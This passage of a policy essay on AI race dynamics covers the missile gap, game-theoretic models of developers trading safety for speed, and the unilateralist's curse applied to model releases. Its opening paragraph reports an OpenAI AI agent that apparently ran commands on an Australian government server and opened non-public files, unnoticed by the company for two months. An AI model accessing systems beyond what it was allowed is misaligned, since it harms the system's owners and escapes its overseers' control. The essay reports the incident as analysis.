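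If Australian security staff had caught the intruder on 18 June, they would have seen someone running commands on a government server and opening non-public files, as a foreign spy would. If they had traced the activity to OpenAI and asked about it, the company might well have denied it in good faith, because it did not find the evidence for another two months, and the true explanation would then have sounded like a cover story.

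Australia and the United States are close allies, so Australia was never likely to see the intrusion as a hostile act. A Chinese ministry that found the same intruder during a crisis over Taiwan would have much less reason to believe that an American company had lost track of an AI agent. It would also have to consider that a real attacker could use the same excuse. A hotline between the American and Chinese governments would help only once someone at the company knew what had happened.

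### The missile gap

The United States made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies knew that the missile worked, but not how many the Soviets were building. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By early 1960 they had lowered the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200.

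The true number in 1961 was about four.

The agencies had largely estimated what Soviet factories could produce, but they had to guess what Soviet leaders had decided to order. The guesses tended to suit the interests of the people making them. In 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by the middle of the following year. The Army and Navy expected about 50 from the same evidence. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the higher figures by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

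President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because American U-2 spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not cite them in public without exposing a secret programme. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. From August 1960 American satellites photographed far more of the Soviet Union than the planes had, and in September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Even that estimate, which was still too high, showed that the United States was ahead, because it already had dozens of intercontinental missiles.

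By then the error had helped create support for a large American build-up, which continued after the evidence changed. The Kennedy administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. Khrushchev's bluff also hurt him. In October 1961 Washington announced that it was ahead, and many historians think he secretly sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up the shortfall.

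Fear of the missile gap did not lead to a preventive attack, and the United States had a large bomber force to rely on while it waited for better evidence. Intelligence agencies were also counting large missiles that sat on launch pads and had to be moved by rail, so satellite photographs could settle the question in about a year. An AI lead could appear and disappear in that time without being visible in photographs.

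### Would faster progress make things clearer?

Kreps, who argues that a faster and more open race would be safer, attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty between the superpowers. She expects something similar in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but no one can tell who has which capabilities. She thinks AGI itself could help, because leaders could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to predict how a rival might interpret a move before they made it. If rivals' systems produced similar forecasts, the two sides would be less likely to misread each other.

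The openness she has in mind would come from published evaluations, the size of data centres and companies' disclosures. She accepts that governments might treat an AI's forecasts as neutral truth and repeat its mistakes, among other risks. To address these risks, she proposes combining speed with openness, using compute tracking, hardware audits and measurements of energy use.

Brundage, in the same volume, worries about dangers that knowing more about a rival would not remove. One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they cause serious harm before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Another is that a hurried developer loses control of its own AI. Brundage also thinks that AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models. If so,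 a theft could make a government's correct estimate of a rival's lead wrong within days. Rendall and colleagues share the concern about losing control, and add that a race itself makes governments less sure of the balance of power and more afraid that it is moving against them.

The disagreement is partly about when AGI will arrive. Kreps assumes it is at least 15 years away, so in her view going faster could remove many years of suspicion. If Brundage's forecast of 2027 is right, the ambiguous period is nearly over, and going faster would mostly leave less time for diplomacy and safety work.

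Kreps gets some support from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves while competing fiercely. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's researchers found models getting better at AI research and harder to measure at the same time. So far, speed has made at least one important thing, how capable the models are, less clear. The missile gap supports the same conclusion. Americans stopped overestimating the Soviet force because they got better cameras while the Soviets were building slowly, and a faster Soviet programme would have confirmed American fears.

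Kreps therefore makes a better case for openness than for speed, although it is disputed whether competitors become more careful when they know more. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure may make rivals less willing to be open. If so, a faster race could destroy the transparency that was meant to make it safe.

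## When do competitors give up safety for speed?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to examine how AI developers behave when they know more about one another. It finds that this knowledge often leads them to take less care. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice.

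### A race between two teams

In the model, each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI. It also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

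A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by 0.2. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader would then cut its precautions to stay ahead, the follower would cut again, and so on until the follower would gain nothing by overtaking.

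To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − 0.2, which makes winning worth about *s* − 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). These values are equal when *s* is 0.2 divided by enmity. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could still win by cutting its safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. But it gets the same payoff by letting its rival win, because the rival has a 40% chance of success and the follower values that success at 0.5.

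The winner's safety doesn't depend on how capable the teams are. Even two brilliant teams would take no precautions if they were equally matched. A mediocre team would take every precaution if its lead were at least as large as the enmity.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: neither team knows either team's capability, each team knows only its own, or each team knows both. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are random values between zero and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters in the race relative to cutting corners.

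| Maximum capability | Enmity | Disaster risk if neither knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Competition is safest when teams have no idea where they stand, because each team already has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would improve that chance a little but make every win more dangerous.

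When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones mostly don't, because strong teams expect to win anyway. The winner is then likely to have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, even two very strong teams will cut corners if their capabilities are close. When the range of capabilities is wide, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, which is why disclosure raises the risk in the second and fourth rows.

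In the third row, disclosure lowers the risk. A team with the highest possible capability takes two-thirds of full precautions if it knows only its own capability, because its rival might be just behind. If it can see that it leads by 0.5, it takes full precautions.

More competitors usually increase the risk, since someone is more likely to be close behind. With a maximum capability of 2, enmity of 1 and full disclosure, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

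### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number called decisiveness. When decisiveness is 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time. This rises to 77% when decisiveness is 6 and 98% when it is 20. If decisiveness is infinite, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

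Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by giving up precautions. It also affects whether disclosure makes the race safer. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when decisiveness (how strongly an advantage in capability determines the winner) is below about 6, the race is safer if both states know each other's capability. Above that, it is safer if each knows only its own. Two states that know they are level have the most to gain from cutting corners when a small advantage settles the race, so they also become cautious fastest as luck matters more. A weak state that can't see its rival's capability keeps taking risks for longer.

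The race to build the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. With it so unclear how to build a bomb, physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union kept publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments thought the way to build one was much clearer. By 1944 the Manhattan Project's total cost had reached 0.4% of American GDP. The project tested a bomb in 1945, even though some of its physicists still worried slightly that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

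Disclosure might have helped in that case. Germany was far from a bomb, and Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly think the Americans might not have rushed during the missile gap if the Soviets had shown what they really had.

Their example of harmful disclosure is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but the Soviet launch showed how close the race was, and the United States began to hurry. One American launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but barely test it. It isn't clear whom South Africa was racing, and the missile gap mostly led to the building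 of more missiles, whereas the model is about accidents with a new technology.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Each state then benefits less from its own care, because the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway. A state that fears disasters will also cut corners if its rival fears them less.

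### The laggard that can still win

A country that is behind can also deploy the AI it has before it knows how to make it safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe analyse when states do this. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. A capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader will deploy anyway, but catching up reduces the shared risk.

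Suppose a laggard that waits has a 10% chance of winning safely, and otherwise its rival wins safely. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a 30% chance of losing to its rival. With the payoffs Armstrong and colleagues use, deploying is better once enmity exceeds 0.5. If the laggard's system were weaker, so that deploying gave it only a 15% chance of winning with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to exceed about 0.86. If the laggard caught up, so that waiting gave it a 50% chance of winning, it would wait at any level of enmity.

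Making the technology safer can raise the chance of disaster. At enmity 0.4, the laggard in the example waits, and there is no disaster. But suppose engineers halve the risk of disaster from deploying to 15%, so that the rival wins in the remaining 45% of cases. Deploying is now worth 0.67 to the laggard and waiting 0.64, so it deploys, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call this risk compensation. It happens only when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technology. If they would deploy it anyway, making it safer lowers the chance of disaster.

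Some experimental evidence suggests that being behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired human participants in a game where they repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their choices also depended on what their opponent did and how they themselves had started, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. These results may not carry over to governments and companies, because people playing a short game don't answer to generals, shareholders or voters.

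These models suggest fairly clearly that disclosure helps when it shows that one side is far ahead, when luck still matters a lot, or when the rivals don't hate the idea of each other winning. It does harm when it shows hostile rivals that they are nearly level and that a small advantage will settle the race. The openness that Kreps recommends would therefore be most useful early on. Openness that lets a rival copy the technology can calm a hostile laggard that was about to gamble, but it can also turn a country that had given up into a serious competitor. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

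A laboratory can warn others about a dangerous capability only after finding evidence of it, so a safety warning also hints at how far the laboratory has got. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a warning sometimes makes a rival speed up even though it proves that the danger is real. Voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident if preventing accidents is all the laboratory gains from them, because it would keep quiet if it expected a warning to raise the risk. Warnings may not lower the risk if someone pays laboratories to report. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can make each warning much less likely to speed up a rival.

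### The prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the race as a game between two countries. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of accidents, misuse and war.

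Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, a cautious country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates, and the shared cost is 10. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is the amount a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating, which here is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

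If the shared cost is 30 instead, the payoffs change:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

Now a country does best by copying its rival. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to accelerate, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two-thirds, which is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost (20 ÷ 30). If the cost were 100, any chance above 20% would be enough. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier in this model, but two governments that both want restraint can still race if they misjudge each other.

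### What repetition changes

Countries revisit their decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving and ending the game. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI progress and choose again.

The benefits countries receive before AGI arrives can make caution worthwhile. In the first table, accelerating gains a country 10 if its rival holds back. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back is stable as long as it yields at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, holding back has to yield at least 10 more per round.

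Countries can also threaten to retaliate. In a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country gets 5 if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate and 6 if it accelerates alone. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, holding back is worth 105 and accelerating first is worth about 90. With a 50% chance, both choices are worth 65. Above 50%, accelerating first is worth more, because the race will probably end before retaliation does much harm.

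Repetition is therefore most helpful while AGI is far away. The two countries could cooperate for years, only for the threat to stop working just as the technology becomes dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assumed a constant chance of AGI and left a changing one for later work, but their formula already suggests that the threat weakens as that chance rises. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, which may be hard if the only evidence is a data centre's cooling towers. And if both countries knew which round would be the last, neither would hold back in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

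### When uncertainty stops slowing the race

Uncertainty normally makes investors cautious, because the more uncertain a project is, the more they gain by waiting. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability. Building it today yields an expected profit of 10. An investor who can wait a year to learn its value will build only if it is worth 160, for an expected profit of 30. If the possible values were 200 and 20, building today would still yield an expected profit of 10, but waiting would yield 50.

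A rival can eliminate the gain from waiting. If a competitor will build the only factory the market needs while the investor waits, the investor gets nothing by waiting and does better to build immediately for an expected 10. Economists who study such races have found that both sides may still wait when uncertainty is very high. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that uncertainty no longer holds rivals back when only the winner gets the prize but a disaster would harm everyone. Tan also describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

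In Tan's model, two states can deploy AGI. Suppose a safe AGI would be worth 100, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that would do 200 in damage to each state. A state that deploys has an expected payoff of −60 (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10). If its rival deploys instead, the state gets none of the benefit but faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −100. The state therefore deploys, because it expects to lose less that way.

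The disaster makes no difference to this choice because it subtracts 100 from both options. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state will deploy before its rival whenever AGI is worth more than 20, which is the deployment cost of 10 divided by the 50% chance of success. But the benefit to that state outweighs the risks only if AGI is worth more than 220. The range from 20 to 220 is the suicide region. A worse disaster makes this region larger. If the cost of disaster doubles from 200 to 400, the upper limit rises to 420 and the lower one stays at 20. A planner who cared about both states would wait until AGI was worth 420 even at the original cost of 200, because the disaster would hit both.

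Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't attack normally survives. With the same numbers, a state would gain from striking first only if it valued victory at more than 220, and that threshold would rise as war became more destructive.

Neither of Tan's thresholds depends on uncertainty about how valuable AGI will be, so that uncertainty no longer gives the states a reason to wait, though it doesn't push them to deploy either. Tan argues that uncertainty about how close the rival is can push them, because a state that can't rule out an imminent rival launch may feel it has to go first. Proof that the rival is years away would remove that pressure, but proof that it is about to finish could lead the laggard to rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that disclosure is most dangerous when the race is close and decisive.

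A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, going first lowers its expected loss from disaster by 20 units. In this example, it would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the rival from deploying one. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger this motive becomes, so Tan expects that a serious but survivable AI accident might speed up the race.

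### Does the rival have to deploy?

Tan's result depends on each state choosing between deploying and letting its rival deploy. But both states could also wait, and then neither would lose anything. If there is some chance that the rival will hold back, the severity of the disaster matters again. In the example, deploying yields −60, so waiting is better if the chance that the rival won't deploy is above 40%. If the disaster would mean a loss of 400, a 20% chance is enough.

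Tan acknowledges this difference from the RAND model and defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. That may be right about investment, but deploying a system that could cause a catastrophe is a separate decision, and a government that has spent years racing could still decide against it. The shared cost also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' model, but only when the rival accelerates, because both payoffs then include it.

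*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down, rather than only choose when to deploy. They choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are not too far above the safe level, but both race if they are well beyond it. A higher risk of disaster favours slowing down, contrary to what the cancellation effect would suggest, because a firm's own speed changes the danger it faces in this model. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI could. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain in such a game.

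Waiting could also be worth much more than Tan's comparison suggests. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time spent on safety research, although each extra year helps less. If one year of research gives a 50% chance, a second raises it to 75%. Deploying would then yield a gain of 15 instead of a loss of 60. But a state can use the second year only if it trusts its rival to wait as well. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing slows safety research itself. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with systems at each level of capability.

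### What if the winner doesn't take all?

The main objection to all these models is that their payoffs are assumptions. Tan writes that the first state to reach AGI would effectively end the other's sovereignty. A reader who doubts this, as Fearon does for states with nuclear weapons, can reasonably doubt Tan's conclusion. The runner-up might do better than the winner by copying its work and avoiding its mistakes. Abraham and colleagues call this second-mover advantage plausible and significant, and admit that it would change their game.

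Modellers can reply that countries may race even if the winner doesn't take everything. In the prisoner's dilemma above, where being first is worth 100, both countries accelerate unless being second is worth at least 60. In the example from Tan, the race continues until the loser gets at least 40% of the prize. A treaty that promised the loser a quarter would raise the value at which states deploy only from 20 to 40. These shares are large, and a state would also have to believe that the winner would hand them over, which is the commitment problem again.

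*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the prize to see when competitors would give up safety for speed. Its scale runs from 0, where losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The paper concludes that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes a safety level of 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, though the 0.85 is a guess.

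Another reply is that leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, even if they are mistaken. This makes the models more useful for explaining a race than for predicting one, because an analyst would first have to find out what the leaders believe. It also means a government could reduce the danger by persuading its rival that coming second would be tolerable.

The models' numbers deserve much less trust than the directions of the effects they predict. Enmity and decisiveness have no units of measurement, so no one can say whether the real race resembles the 80% case or the 60% one. Most of the models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, which is a poor fit for an American race among private companies, and none allows for sabotage of the leader by a country that is behind. The finding that lower enmity makes a race safer is more convincing because it holds in Armstrong and colleagues'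 model whatever the teams know, and both Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached it with different assumptions about luck and timing.

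## Why can the most confident actor decide for everyone?

In the racing models, a race without enmity is safe. But actors who all want the best for everyone may still disagree about whether a step is wise, and if any of them can take it alone, the most optimistic one decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone.

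The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most.

### One mistake is enough

Suppose a step has a true value of −1, meaning that it does more harm than good, but no actor knows this. Each actor estimates the value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and takes the step if its estimate is above zero. A single actor will do so only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. If *p* is that probability, the chance that at least one of *N* independent actors takes the step is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is 58% for five actors and 82% for ten.

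The table shows how this chance changes with the size of the errors and with how much the actors' errors have in common.

| Number of actors | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 1, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | 84% | 41% |
| 10 | 21% | 82% | 98% | 54% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and the estimates are right on average. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate, which determines what happens, gets further above it.

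Greater uncertainty makes the problem worse because large errors become more common. Correlated errors reduce it, since actors who rely on the same evidence tend to reach the same conclusion. If their errors were identical, ten actors would be no more likely to take the step than one. But they would then all make the same mistakes, and none of them would object.

### Three decisions about AI

The curse is most dangerous when nobody can undo the step, as with publishing a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model that month and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that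 would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

Moonshot's decision may not have been a mistake, since the best American models got much further in the same simulation and the simulated network had no active defenders. But Moonshot made the decision alone, and more developers will soon face similar ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Within a year, five companies could have a dangerous capability that one has today, and each would make its own judgment about whether to publish it.

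Those opinions differ widely. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published describes open-weight models as part of the foundation of American leadership in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, accepts that open weights have benefits but calls it irresponsible to release the weights of a model that could create weapons of mass destruction. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. If skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding it may hurt the defenders more. The curse can explain why a harmful release happens, but not whether a particular release is harmful.

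Deploying a system with too little testing is usually easier to reverse, as long as the developer keeps the weights. Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse is milder when an action can be reversed, though damage may occur before anyone notices the problem. Companies' errors about safety are probably correlated, because they train their models in similar ways and use many of the same tests. This makes one company less likely to deploy something the others would reject, but it also makes all of them more likely to miss the same flaw.

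The third decision is whether to sabotage a rival. Suppose a country is two years from AGI, and five governments would each attack its data centres if they believed it was less than a year away. If their estimates have a standard deviation of one year, a government would attack only if its estimate was too low by more than one standard deviation. As in the first example, the chance that at least one attacks is 58%. The same could happen inside a single government if the leader acted on the most alarming report from any agency. During the missile gap, that would have meant believing the Air Force over the Army and Navy. Deterrence by sabotage would have a similar weakness, because every state able to carry out the threat could misjudge when to do so.

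Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which one person acted on a mistaken belief about a rival's progress. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell no one. Other scientists were doing similar experiments, so his silence might only have delayed the bomb. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. In Bostrom et al.'s account, this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

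### Remedies for actors who trust one another

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who could each take a step alone should hold back enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can do this by sharing information, adjusting their own estimates, or letting the group or an agreed body decide. The table compares several decision methods for five actors whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

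| How the group decides | A harmful step (value −1) goes ahead | A good step (value +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One named actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone can block | 0.01% | 58% |

Even an arbitrary choice of decision-maker helps. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person decides, which keeps the risk at 16% however many people could act. Voting and averaging are much better because they use everyone's judgement, but they lose some of this advantage when the actors make the same mistakes. If the five actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging still leads to the harmful step about 10% of the time.

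In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues use the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" to mean that an actor who disagrees with a group decision like this can keep arguing against it, as long as it complies.

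Actors who cannot communicate can still correct for the curse. An actor's choice to go ahead matters only if everyone else holds back, probably because they thought the step was a bad idea. Each actor should therefore require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting. If the true values of possible steps average zero and vary as much as the errors in actors' estimates, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful step from about 50% to 9%.

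*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, considers 15 people who could each publish a risky paper and whose private impressions of it are 75% accurate. If everyone followed their own impression, a harmful paper would almost certainly appear. But if everyone stayed silent because the others probably disapproved, their silence would reveal nothing about what they thought, so it would give no one a reason to stay silent. In the equilibrium that the post derives, a person who thinks publication is a good idea should publish only about 15% of the time. Even if everyone did this, a harmful paper would still appear 43% of the time by the post's formulas, compared with 2% under a majority vote.

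### Remedies for rivals

Rivals have good reasons to hide what they know or to lie about it. A laboratory's safety warning can reveal its progress, and a government that shares its evidence about a foreign AI project may expose its spies. A company may call a competitor's release unsafe just to delay it.

A trusted evaluator can solve part of this problem. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The companies can learn from the same testers without showing their models to one another. But the scheme is voluntary and covers American companies. When CAISI and AISI worked together on Kimi K3, neither agency had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the model's weights.

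Deferring to the group is even harder for rivals. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but a government may think that its own AGI would be good and that a rival's would be catastrophic. It could accept everything they say about error and still want to go first. Companies have a similar problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that competition puts a developer at a disadvantage if it holds back alone.

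An actor may also refuse to accept the group's decision. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four countries agree to abide by a majority vote on a geoengineering project, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. They suggest that the others might exclude it, partly to encourage compliance. Exclusion would not stop the fifth country from proceeding, though. If the other four held back, the chance of a harmful step would fall from 58% to 16%, but the least cooperative country would make the decision.

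An actor can raise its own threshold for acting without trusting its rivals, so this remedy is the most likely to work between them. A leader considering sabotage could ask why allies with similar intelligence have not acted. Their restraint is useful evidence only if they were able to act and would have done so had they thought it wise. They may lack the means or hope that someone else will take the risk.

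In 2026 the United States set up a makeshift version of an agreed body for making these decisions. That spring the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently in part because of the model's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that companies should not make such decisions alone, but criticises the government for acting without legal authority or clear thresholds. In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order was voluntary and created no licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

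Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone and said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to a Reuters report in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

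Such a system can stop the most optimistic American company from deciding for everyone, but it cannot correct the government's own errors, which outsiders will struggle to spot if officials do not explain their decisions. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that when everyone defers to national laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the most permissive government decides. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 about five weeks after Washington's order to Anthropic.

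Another approach is to reduce the number of actors who could take the step. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, recommends institutions that make these situations rarer. For AI, better protection against the theft of model weights would be one way to do this. Going from ten actors to two would lower the chance in the first example from 82% to 29%, although the remaining two would have more power over everyone else.

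### When one actor can block a good step

The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If a good step needs everyone's consent, one overly pessimistic actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council veto as an example, though they accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than different views of the common good.

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ran into this problem in November 2026. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the failure to both American and Russian opposition. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You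 cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Even without conflicting interests, all 128 would almost never agree to a good treaty if each had an independent 16% chance of mistaking it for a bad one.

A body that governs dangerous AI by unanimous consent would block useful safety rules as well as reckless steps, because any member could veto either. Majority voting would let far more good rules through and still stop most reckless steps, though not as many as unanimity would. But a powerful state may not join a body that can outvote it.

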